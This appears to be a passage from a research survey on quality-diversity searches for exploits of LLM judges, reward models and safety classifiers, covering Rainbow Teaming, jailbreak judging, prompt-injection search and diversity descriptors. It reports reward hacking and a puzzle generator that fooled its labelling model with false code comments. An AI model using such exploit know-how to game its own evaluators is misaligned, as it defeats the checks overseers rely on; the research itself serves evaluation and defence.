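After the attack, a filter keeps the responses that exceed the threshold and cause far more disagreement than ordinary responses. Each becomes the rejected response in a training pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the preferred one. Nobody has to label these pairs, because the method assumes that the adversarial response is worse. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the attack on it.

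Four people and two language models compared adversarial responses with ordinary ones to check whether the adversarial responses were worse. The table shows how often each reference confirmed that the target had preferred the worse response.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
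| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For the second model, the success rate ranges from 24 to 83 percent depending on who checks. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, because the people judged only 50 pairs per method and the language models had to prefer the same response in both orders. Language models can also confirm more cases than people do. For an older synonym-swapping attack on the Skywork model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56 percent of the cases and people only 20 percent.

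Disagreement is a useful signal only when it is large. In the test with a stand-in for human values, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with it among adversarial responses (−0.70). A search that treated every small disagreement as a failure would therefore collect mostly noise.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired reward models also kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

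The failed attack shows only that this attacker could no longer find responses on which the two models disagreed in the right way. Such responses may remain, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss responses that all the reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's examples made the final language model worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. An archive could supply more varied examples, but with the same two reward models it could still miss responses that both overrate.

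### A search that fooled its own evaluator

People could decide the cases that models can't, but labelling every candidate in a search would take too long. Searches therefore use an automatic evaluator, but they can end up exploiting the evaluator itself. This happened in an early version of Rainbow Teaming, according to Samvelyan's account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Rainbow Teaming looks for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. Its target is the language model, so its evaluator has the same role as the reference check in a search for judge failures. In the early version, the quality score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's response was unsafe. The search found some prompts that broke the target's safeguards, but it also found prompts that drew safe responses the classifier mislabelled as unsafe. These scored just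 as well, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. According to Samvelyan, the altered prompts were so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) reproduced the problem in a controlled comparison. One version of the search used the score from a safety classifier called Llama Guard, and the other used a language model that compared responses. The score-based version did better when Llama Guard evaluated the results but worse when GPT-4 did, so it would have looked like the better method if Llama Guard had been the only evaluator.

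This was hard to predict from Llama Guard's agreement with people. On 100 prompt-response pairs, it agreed with human raters 78 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent agreement among the raters themselves. An evaluator can thus be almost as reliable as a person on a sample of cases and still fail when a search looks for its mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a related case in ACES, a search for programming puzzles, where misleading comments in the code caused the model that sorted puzzles into cells to misclassify them.

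Samvelyan and colleagues switched to pairwise comparison. A language model reads the target's responses to the new prompt and to the current elite, and decides which is more unsafe. It repeats this several times with the order of the responses swapped, and the majority verdict is used. One advantage is that a comparison has no maximum. Once an elite has a probability of 1, no candidate can score higher, and the score-based search stopped updating its archive when it reached this point. Coarse scores cause a similar problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a GPT-5 judge asked for scores from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, so 67 percent of pairs tied. Direct comparison recovered much of the lost information.

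Comparison can also cancel out a trick that both texts use. If an elite already contains wording that inflates scores, a new candidate gains no advantage from the same wording. Comparison may also resist such wording when only one text contains it. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that optimized universal phrases affected comparisons much less than separate scores.

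Other tricks fool a judge more often when it compares responses than when it scores them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses and rewrote the one that a judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35 percent of cases when it compared the responses, and in 9 percent when it scored them separately. In another test, where the responses were designed to be equally good, separate scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but judges making comparisons declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent. A judge that has to choose between equally good responses may choose based on style.

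These results don't contradict Raina and colleagues, since optimized phrases and changes of tone are different kinds of attack. Neither format is safe against every attack. Both studies mostly used models that are now old and small, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

Comparison also changes the search. The archive no longer has a number for each elite, so computing a QD-score requires a separate evaluator. Preferences can be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so a cell can keep changing its elite without improving. If the comparing model is also the judge under test, the repeated votes in both orders use up the query budget several times faster.

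### Safety judges against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the best measurements of how judges perform under attack. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to four language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using five methods: plain requests repeated many times, a gradient attack called GCG, a version of GCG that also uses a judge's feedback, best-of-N with scrambled characters, and iterative rewriting. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs before people labelled them.

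This produced 6,642 labelled outputs. The researchers labelled 2,370, and hired labellers who had passed a short test labelled the rest. A check of 90 of the hired labellers' assignments found 95 percent agreement on whether an output was harmful. Labels ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 and above counting as harmful. The labels were based on whether the model had tried to comply, so useless instructions could still count as harmful. A judge that looked for workable instructions would disagree with these labels but would not necessarily be wrong.

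The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs among those that StrongREJECT flagged, but it swaps their percentages. If the counts are right, as the paper's description of the ratings suggests, about 78 percent of the flagged outputs were false alarms.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 outputs, in which half the outputs for each combination of model and attack were harmful. The judges' accuracy depended on both the attack and the model attacked. On plain requests, for instance, one judge correctly classified 45 percent of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

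Changing the cutoff between safe and unsafe didn't solve the problem. The researchers measured how often one judge, JailJudge, ranked a random harmful output above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.64 for GCG but only 0.48 for the version that learns from a judge's feedback. This would be expected if the feedback had taught the attack to exploit judges, but the result comes from a single combination of judge and model. Across the attacks, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as optimization went on.

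Combining judges didn't help much either. Averaging their scores gave no clear correlation with the human ratings, and for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. The researchers also measured how accurate each judge was on outputs that the other three got wrong:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | When the other three are wrong | When only one of the other three is right |
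|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 17% | 34% |
| HarmBench classifier | 59% | 30% | 45% |
| Aegis Guard | 51% | 23% | 35% |
| JailJudge | 56% | 18% | 37% |

The judges tended to fail on the same outputs. If their mistakes were independent, accuracy would be about the same across each row. The sample probably exaggerates this overlap, because StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless output in it, and a text that one judge gets wrong is more likely to mislead others. But a search for judge failures selects texts in much the same way, so the warning still applies.

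### Errors that the judge and its reference share

The judges in that study were specialized safety classifiers, but a frontier model isn't necessarily a safer reference, because frontier models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40), so using a model from another company didn't avoid the problem.

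The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. A frontier model may therefore be a good reference for testing a small judge, but a poor one for testing another frontier model. A small model's mistakes would be more independent of a frontier judge's, but there would be many more of them, since the open-weight judges averaged only 66 percent accuracy.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much information as

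$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two. Kohli used 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time, although some of the questions also divided the human labellers.

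The search misses the judge's errors when the reference makes the same ones. Suppose the judge and the reference are each wrong on 10 percent of cases, and each case has only two possible verdicts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of cases and the judge alone is wrong on 9 percent, so disagreements reveal 90 percent of the judge's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 percent of cases and the judge alone on 4.5 percent, so disagreements reveal only 45 percent of the judge's errors. Either way, the reference is wrong in half of the disagreements, because the two are equally accurate.

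A map scored by a flawed reference shows where two judges disagree, which is not always where the judge under test is wrong. If the reference wrongly scores a good text as worse, that text can occupy a cell and exclude a real exploit with a smaller gain. Repeated measurement removes an elite that got its cell through a lucky score, but it won't remove this text if the reference makes the same mistake every time.

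People can check the filled cells quickly, since a grid of 25 cells has at most 25 elites. The empty cells are harder to check, because when the judge and the reference make the same error, there is no disagreement to record. To find such errors, someone would have to read candidates from those cells that the judge scored highly and the reference approved.

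## Choosing the dimensions along which failures are sorted

Once the reference check establishes that a text is an exploit, the descriptor determines whether it counts as different from those already in the archive. Two exploits are of the same kind if they land in the same grid cell, so readers need to know how the grid is defined to interpret a coverage figure.

### The same failures on two grids

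Suppose a search against a mathematics judge has found six exploits. Each is a wrong solution with some added text. (The example is invented.)

| Exploit | What the added text does | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims that someone checked the answer | Short | Before the answer |
| 2 | Claims that someone checked the answer | Medium | Before the answer |
| 3 | Claims that someone checked the answer | Long | Before the answer |
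| 4 | Claims that someone checked the answer | Short | After the answer |
| 5 | Claims that someone checked the answer | Medium | After the answer |
| 6 | Repeats the wrong answer | Long | After the answer |

One tester sorts a set of exploits by what the added text does, using six types: claims that the answer was checked, repetition, appeals to authority, irrelevant working, flattery and decorative formatting. The exploits fill two of the six cells, so coverage is 33 percent. Another tester sorts the same exploits by the length and position of the added text. Three lengths and two positions also give six cells, but the exploits fill all of them, so coverage is 100 percent.

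If retraining the judge to ignore claims of checking would remove the first five exploits, the first grid gives the better count of weaknesses. But if the judge rewards any added text, all six exploits have the same cause and both grids overcount. The grid also affects which exploits the search keeps. On the first grid, exploits 1 to 5 share a cell, so the archive keeps only one of them.

More refined diversity statistics also depend on the choice of grid. *ASPIRE* (2026), which looks for ways to plant malicious instructions in the material that AI agents read, sorts its findings by consequence, method and where the instruction was hidden, and reports two indices for each dimension. The Gini–Simpson index, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, is the probability that two randomly drawn findings belong to different categories, where $p_k$ is the share of findings in category $k$. Normalized Shannon entropy measures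 how evenly the findings spread over all the available categories. Using both makes it harder to mistake a few stray hits in rare categories, or an even spread over only some categories, for broad diversity. But for the six exploits above, the Gini–Simpson index is 0.28 on the first grid and 0.83 on the second.

### Four kinds of descriptor

| Descriptor | Who defines it | Cost per candidate | Main way it can mislead |
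|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made categories | The tester, in advance | None if the edit fixes the category, otherwise a person's time | Leaves out failures that nobody anticipated |
| Labels from a language model | The tester writes the question and the model answers it | At least one model call | The model may err, or the text may fool it |
| Measured quantities, such as length | The tester picks them and a program measures them | Almost none | The quantity may have nothing to do with why the judge failed |
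| Learned or embedding-based distances | Mostly the data that trained the model | A small computation, plus a person's time to interpret the groups | Texts can be far apart and exploit the same weakness |

Shihab and Afrin used a hand-made grid of edit types and sizes. They warn that two edits in the same cell may differ a lot in meaning and that new families of edits may lie outside the grid, so they claim coverage only of the edits that the grid describes. Choosing good categories also takes expertise, and *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) notes that even an expert's choice may miss important relationships.

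Measured quantities are the easiest to reproduce. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes generated programs partly by their number of lines, the complexity of their branching, and an embedding, a vector that represents a text's meaning. Word overlap also takes little compute to measure. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated red teaming, uses one minus Self-BLEU as its main diversity score. This score rises as prompts share fewer words, so a single trick in ten different wordings looks diverse. The paper also reports two embedding-based distances, which capture other aspects of how the prompts vary.

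Embeddings can capture more than wording, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that attacks spread widely in embedding space need not differ in style or in the kind of harm they cause. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) supports this with an experiment. It compared a search whose cells came from an embedding model with searches whose cells came from the programming skills a puzzle requires. The embedding-based search produced puzzles that were diverse when measured with its own embedding model, but much less diverse when measured with a second embedding model or the skill labels. The paper's main method, which used skill labels, did well on all three measures.

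Some methods learn the descriptor from the solutions found so far, so nobody has to choose the dimensions for the search, but researchers still tend to choose dimensions when they report results. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), for example, learns its own cells but measures coverage on a hand-coded grid. Adding learned dimensions can also lower the share of high-quality solutions, as it did in *AutoQD* (2025) when the number of dimensions went from one to four on a simulated walking robot.

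### Coarse cells and fine cells

The tester also has to decide how large the cells should be. Large cells can hide distinct failures, because the archive keeps only the strongest failure in each. If "confident language" is one cell, an exploit that cites a made-up textbook may displace one that claims to have done a second calculation, even though the two may need different fixes.

Fine cells have the opposite fault. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps prompts that make language models respond harmfully. A language model rated each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirect it was and how much authority it claimed. Dividing both scales into 25 intervals gave 625 cells. The search on Llama-3-8B filled 394 of them, and the paper counts the 370 with a harm score above 0.5 as distinct vulnerability niches.

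Each interval is only 0.04 wide, so a paraphrase that moves one rating by that much can add a niche. On a five-by-five grid, the same prompts could fill at most 25 cells. Munshi and colleagues also describe the whole Llama-3-8B map as a single region of failure, so the same result can be counted as 370 niches or one region. They acknowledge that using two dimensions loses information. The cells may be too fine on the two rated scales and too coarse on everything else, because unrelated tricks with the same ratings share a cell.

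Coverage also depends on how many cells one candidate may occupy. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), a classifier rates how well each sound fits each cell. Coverage was complete from the first seed when a sound could take every cell in which it beat the occupant, but reached 57 percent when a sound could take only the cell it fitted best.

Methods without cells still require a choice of scale. In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), as in the method of Lin and colleagues, a solution's influence fades with distance, and someone has to set how quickly. As the range of influence shrinks towards zero, the score becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a fine grid.

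### Language models as sorters

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* was an early method that used a language model to produce both the quality score and the descriptor. It scored an opinion piece by prompting the model to judge whether the text was a good one on the requested topic, then computing the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It placed the piece on the map in the same way, using the model's probabilities that the opinion was positive or negative. This scale had 20 intervals, which were narrower towards the ends because equal steps in the model's output didn't match equal steps in meaning.

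Bradley and colleagues tested the labels on 140 texts. Two people each sorted every text into one of three categories, one of which was neutral. They agreed 73 percent of the time, and the model agreed with a reader equally often. When both readers agreed, the model matched them 82 percent of the time, or 95 percent excluding texts they both called neutral. The model therefore sorted texts into these broad categories about as reliably as a person.

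The quality scores were less reliable. Bradley and colleagues suspected reward hacking, because human readers no longer liked texts more when their scores were near-perfect. This may have inflated the method's results. By the model's scores, the search clearly beat repeated sampling from a fixed prompt. When people rated the texts, the two methods scored almost the same, with human QD-scores of 0.772 and 0.767, and the fixed prompt had the higher average quality (4.1 against 3.9 out of 5). The human comparison used only five texts from each of three tasks, too few to show how well either method covered 20 intervals. The result is still a good reason to evaluate a search with something other than the model that guided it.

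Replacing the language model's answers with embedding distances made the hacking worse. The search compared each text with a sentence describing the topic, and the top-scoring texts nearly repeated that sentence. Human readers rated the embedding-guided texts lower in all four paired comparisons.

The tester still has to name the dimensions, and the choice can distort what the search produces. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters. A language model could choose the dimensions instead, but *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that it is hard to get a descriptor that produces useful diversity, even though getting one that seems relevant is easy.

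### When the labels are wrong

The clearest case of a fooled descriptor comes from ACES, a puzzle search by Pourcel and colleagues. ACES picks a random combination of programming skills as its target, shows a language model three puzzles from the nearest filled cells, and asks for new puzzles that require the target skills. A solver attempts each new puzzle 50 times, and ACES discards the puzzle if every attempt fails. A labelling model then lists the skills each remaining puzzle needs, and this list determines the puzzle's cell.

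In preliminary experiments, when asked for an unusual combination of skills, the generator often produced a simple, generic puzzle with a description that falsely listed those skills. The labelling model assigned the skills listed in the description, so the puzzle went into a rare cell. Puzzles in rare cells have little competition when the search selects examples for new prompts, so the mislabelled puzzles appeared repeatedly and the generator imitated their false descriptions.

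Dharna and colleagues give more detail. The archive started with only three puzzles, and the generator put comments at the top of its code listing skills the code didn't use, such as tree traversal. The labelling model tagged the puzzles with those skills, so most of the cells filled up and the archive looked diverse, although it consisted largely of simple scripts. This account differs from the original paper in some details, such as the number of skills (ten instead of 20), but the mechanism is the same.

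To fix this, the final version of ACES hides the generator's claims from the labelling model. A separate model call describes the puzzle without reference to the target skills, and the labelling model labels the puzzle from that description and the code.

The model still made ordinary labelling errors. On 60 puzzles that the researchers labelled by hand, 71 percent of the model's labels were right, and it found 75 percent of the labels that it should have. These errors compound, because a puzzle is in the right cell only if its whole combination of labels is right. If the errors were independent, a puzzle with three labels would have all three right only about 36 percent of the time. ACES filled about 700 of 21,700 possible cells, and some of the filled cells probably hold mislabelled puzzles. But Pourcel and colleagues found that the puzzles were also more diverse when measured with embedding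 models that the search had never used, so mislabelling can't explain the whole result.

When a search exploits errors in the descriptor, it inflates coverage, just as exploiting errors in the score inflates quality. In the early version of Rainbow Teaming, the evaluator's errors filled the archive with prompts that didn't work. In ACES, the puzzles worked but were in the wrong cells. A reference check can't detect this second fault, because six copies of one real exploit under six different labels would all pass.

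Searches against judges are especially prone to labelling errors, because they select text that misleads a language model, and the labelling model may share the judge's weaknesses. A false claim that misleads the judge about a solution may also cause the labelling model to misclassify the exploit. One precaution is to give the labelling model a program-generated record of the changes between the original and altered solutions, and to withhold any commentary from the model that made the changes.

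### Groups that form during the search

A fixed set of categories can't include a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Some methods therefore let the groups form as the search goes on. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, introduced one called ToxSearch-S, which looks for prompts that draw toxic responses from a language model. It sorts prompts into "species" by a distance that combines the prompt's meaning with the response's scores on eight kinds of harmful content:

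$$d = 0.7\,d_{\text{prompt}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{response}}$$

The most toxic prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise goes into a reserve. When at least five prompts in the reserve are close enough together, they become a new species. A species holds at most 25 prompts, and the search stops drawing parents from any species that hasn't improved for seven generations.

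In the first experiments, with five runs, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species. It ended with 12 to 28 species per run, 21 on average. The distance between species was 1.93 times the distance within them, but this is weak evidence that the species are meaningful, since the method forms them by distance. Shelar and Desell leave a human check of the species to future work.

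The advantage in peak toxicity did not recur in a larger test. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), Shelar and Desell ran each method seven times, with 1,000 scored responses per run, and found no significant difference in peak toxicity. They also compared ToxSearch-S with RainbowPlus, which uses a fixed grid of risk categories and attack styles. Among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, RainbowPlus's were further apart on average but ToxSearch-S's formed more separate clusters, so which method found more diverse failures depends on how diversity is measured.

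The number of species depends on the settings too. Shelar and Desell grouped the same 100 starting prompts with different weights in the distance formula, keeping the threshold at 0.25:

| Weight on prompt / response | Median distance | Species | Prompts left in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.43 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.39 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.35 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.31 | 7 | 56 |
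| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.27 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.23 | 5 | 7 |

The responses to these prompts had very similar scores, so giving the scores more weight shrinks all the distances. More prompts then fall within the threshold and form species, but as the weight increases further, the species become so broad that there are fewer of them. The threshold thus serves the same function as cell size.

Even the computing setup affected the number of species. With the same budget, seven runs on a single process ended with 14 to 34 species, and seven runs with four parallel workers ended with 27 to 52. Peak toxicity didn't reliably increase. Shelar and Desell attribute the extra species to the way the system combines results that arrive from several workers at once. The number of species therefore shouldn't be read as the number of weaknesses. The method appeals for testing judges mainly because it could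 group together examples of an unforeseen trick, so that a person could recognize and name it.

### Testing a descriptor

Before trusting a coverage figure, a tester can check whether the descriptor sorts exploits usefully. One way is to have two people sort a sample without seeing the descriptor's labels, then compare its agreement with them to their agreement with each other. The sample should come from the finished archive, because a labelling model that does well on ordinary text may do badly on text selected by the search. An archive of 25 elites is small enough for people to sort in full.

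A second check is to paraphrase each exploit several times without changing the trick, keep the versions that still fool the judge, and count how many stay in the original cell. If many move to other cells, the search can raise its coverage just by rewording exploits, so the cells should be wider or the labelling question clearer. The tester can also add a false statement about the type of exploit, deliberately repeating what the ACES generator did, and see whether the label changes.

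The most informative check is whether the exploits in a cell share a cause. This takes more than one exploit per cell, so the tester needs a log of the candidates the archive discarded. The tester can then remove the suspected feature from each exploit and score it again to see whether that feature caused the gain in score. Suppose the feature is a claim that the answer was checked. If removing it eliminates the gain for only half of a cell's exploits, the cell contains at least two weaknesses. If removing it eliminates the gain in five different cells, those cells may reflect the same weakness. A cell's name can also suggest the wrong cause, as Shihab and Afrin found with their deceptive edits.

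## What theory and open-endedness research say about searching for diversity

An archive diverts some judge calls from improving the strongest exploit to weak elites in unpromising cells. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on whether weak candidates lead to strong ones. Theorists have proved that they sometimes do, and experiments on mazes, image classifiers and competing programs give some idea of when.

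### Where an archive provably helps

Qian and colleagues asked how long MAP-Elites takes to find one good solution, compared with an equally large population that keeps only the highest scorers. Their first problem is to choose at most $k$ of $n$ items so that the chosen set has the highest value. The value must be monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that an item adds no more to a set than it would add to any smaller part of that set:

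$$f(X\cup\{v\})-f(X)\ \ge\ f(Y\cup\{v\})-f(Y)\quad\text{if } X\subseteq Y \text{ and } v\notin Y$$

An example is choosing $k$ test questions that together expose as many of a judge's known errors as possible. Later questions tend to add less, because earlier ones have already exposed some of the same errors.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the comparison is how close each algorithm gets in reasonable time. MAP-Elites finds a set with at least $1-1/e$ (about 63 percent) of the best set's value in an expected $O(n^2(\log n+k))$ evaluations. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a higher fraction. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential expected time to exceed about half of the best value.

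The proof uses the number of items in a set as the descriptor, so the archive has one cell for each size from 0 to $n$. Each mutation adds or removes every item with probability $1/n$. Removing items one at a time eventually puts the empty set in the archive. From there, the proof relies on a known property of these functions: for any set, some single item closes at least $1/k$ of the gap to the best possible value. A good set of size $i$ is therefore one lucky mutation away from a good set of size $i+1$. Only a better set of the same size can replace it, so it stays available as a stepping stone until that mutation happens. After $i$ such additions, the value is at least

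$$\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{i}\right)\cdot \text{OPT}$$

where OPT is the best possible value. With a limit of three items, the guaranteed shares are 33, 56 and 70 percent. For larger limits the final share falls towards 63 percent but never below it.

Qian and colleagues trap the other algorithm with a network of two groups of points, where every point in one group links to every point in the other. The task is to pick $k$ points that touch as many links as possible. Suppose the groups have 12 and 18 points and $k$ is 12. Picking the whole smaller group touches all 216 links, while picking 12 points from the larger group touches only 144. Swapping one of those 12 for a point in the smaller group lowers the total to 139, and the total doesn't rise above 144 until seven points have been swapped. If the population consists of copies of this poor solution, it can escape only through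 a mutation that swaps seven points at once. MAP-Elites still has its smaller sets, and can build a better solution from them one point at a time.

The second problem is weighted set cover, where the aim is to find sets that together contain all $m$ elements and have the lowest total weight. The descriptor is the number of elements covered. MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most $\ln m+1$ times the minimum in polynomial expected time. On some instances, the population algorithm needs exponential expected time to get below $2^{m+1}/m$ times the minimum. With ten elements, these factors are about 3.3 and 205. In one such instance, a single very heavy set covers all ten elements, and ten light sets cover one element each. The population algorithm ranks every incomplete cover below every complete one, so it discards the partial collections of light sets that would lead to the best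 solution.

These exponential times are averages, dominated by rare, very long runs. In the proofs, these are runs where one random starting solution is the trap, all the others are worse, and the search then fills the population with copies of the trap. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem, but the time needed to escape grows even faster. The theorems therefore don't show that a typical run of the simpler algorithm gets stuck.

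The proofs also do not show that an archive is the best way to use a good descriptor. They work by showing that MAP-Elites follows the same steps as a greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful remaining item each time. When choosing up to five of 25 items, the greedy algorithm needs 115 evaluations. The proven bound for MAP-Elites is about 15,600, although actual runs may need far fewer. Someone who understands the problem's structure well enough to choose a good descriptor may therefore not need an archive.

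The theorems also concern only the best solution. Qian and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether one MAP-Elites run produces a better map than a separate search for each cell. That question matters more to someone mapping a judge's failures.

### The time it takes to fill every cell

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, studied how long MAP-Elites takes to fill a map. Their candidates are strings of $n$ zeros and ones, and the descriptor is the number of ones. When each number of ones has its own cell, MAP-Elites fills every cell in an expected $O(n^2\log n)$ evaluations, whatever the scoring function.

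Larger cells can take longer to fill, although there are fewer of them. If each cell spans $k$ consecutive numbers of ones, for a fixed $k$ of at least two, the bound grows as $n^{k+1}$, because the elite may sit at the far edge of its cell, where a mutation has to flip $k$ bits at once to reach the next cell. This happens when the score is the number of ones, because every elite then moves to the upper edge of its cell, so the cells below are hard to reach. Something similar could happen on a grid that sorts exploits by length if the judge rewards length, although a language model can shorten a text in one rewrite.

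A search can fill a cell without finding the best solution for it. The middle cells contain a huge number of strings, and if only one of them scores well, finding it can take exponential time. Likewise, finding a weak exploit of a judge in one cell is no evidence that the cell has no stronger one.

Later theory has moved to problems that by definition require many solutions. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) analyses how long MAP-Elites takes to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network.

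### Testing the assumptions on a language judge

The theorems assume a descriptor matched to the problem, exact scores and mutation by flipping bits. A search for judge exploits may not meet any of these assumptions.

Set size is a good descriptor because adding one item turns a set of size $i$ into a set of size $i+1$. The amount of added text might work the same way, since a short exploit can be extended into a longer one. Types of edit have no such order, and there is little reason to expect an answer that fools the judge by repetition to be one step from one that does so by flattery. Even in theory, the match between descriptor and problem is fragile. Bossek and Sudholt point out that, for one family of functions, swapping the meaning of zero and one at some positions invalidates their proof. *Vector Quantized-Elites* calls dividing the descriptor space the main challenge of MAP-Elites,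 especially when the space has many features or no clear limits, and both are common with text.

For the theorem to apply, the judge's score would also have to show diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. This is plausible for some tricks, since a second confident remark probably adds less than the first. Qian and colleagues extend their result to functions that are only roughly submodular. The guaranteed share is then $1-e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the function is to submodular. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the guarantee is 39 percent. If two phrases have no effect separately but fool the judge together, $\gamma$ is 0 and the guarantee disappears. A tester would particularly want a search to find such combinations, because testing one phrase at a time would miss them.

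The stepping-stone proof also requires that only a better candidate can replace an elite. Noise in an LLM judge's scores can break this rule, although remeasuring elites, as Flageat and colleagues do, makes that less likely.

Bit flipping gives every single-item change a probability of at least $1/(en)$, so the search will make any required change if it runs long enough. A language model that rewrites text has no such minimum. It may propose some useful edits far more often than random flips would, but it may never propose others.

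### Searching for novelty alone

Open-endedness research studies searches that keep producing new things instead of stopping at a goal. It takes biological evolution as its model, and it has supplied much of the experimental case for diversity. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested an extreme version called novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

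$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and an archive of candidates that were novel when the search found them.

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few others had. The harder of two mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before reaching it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for the ordinary search and four for a search that selected robots at random. On the easier maze, novelty search and the ordinary search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations.

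*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison on mazes with stronger deception. In its very hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs and the ordinary search in none. In the hardest maze, novelty search succeeded in 48.

A judge's score would mislead a search in this way if the parts of an exploit lowered the score until all of them were in place. Nobody has shown that this is common. Optimized prompt injections already succeed most of the time, so the score is often a good enough guide to a first exploit. Searching for novelty is more likely to help find exploits that can't be reached by steadily raising the score.

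Novelty search also needs a bounded space to explore. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could reach endless new places without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then solved it in five of 100 runs and ordinary search in two, which is not a significant difference. A search over text can similarly produce endless new wordings that have nothing to do with the judge's errors. A descriptor with a limited number of cells puts some bounds on the search.

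Novelty search still solved the maze consistently with a coarse descriptor that could distinguish only four large squares. With 16 squares, the slowest setting, it took about three times as many evaluations as usual. But when the descriptor was the distance from the exit, it solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots that were far apart could count as the same. This is a reason not to sort exploits of judges only by how much they raise the score, since unrelated exploits can raise it equally.

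### Images that fool a classifier

An image classifier, like a reward model, is a learned evaluator whose score a search can try to raise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to attack two classifiers, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on photographs in 1,000 classes. The archive had a cell for each class, and the quality score was the classifier's confidence that the image belonged to that class. A new image could replace the existing one in any cell where it scored higher.

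The search built images either by changing individual pixels or by evolving small networks that draw patterns with regularities such as symmetry and repetition.

| Classifier | Image type | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
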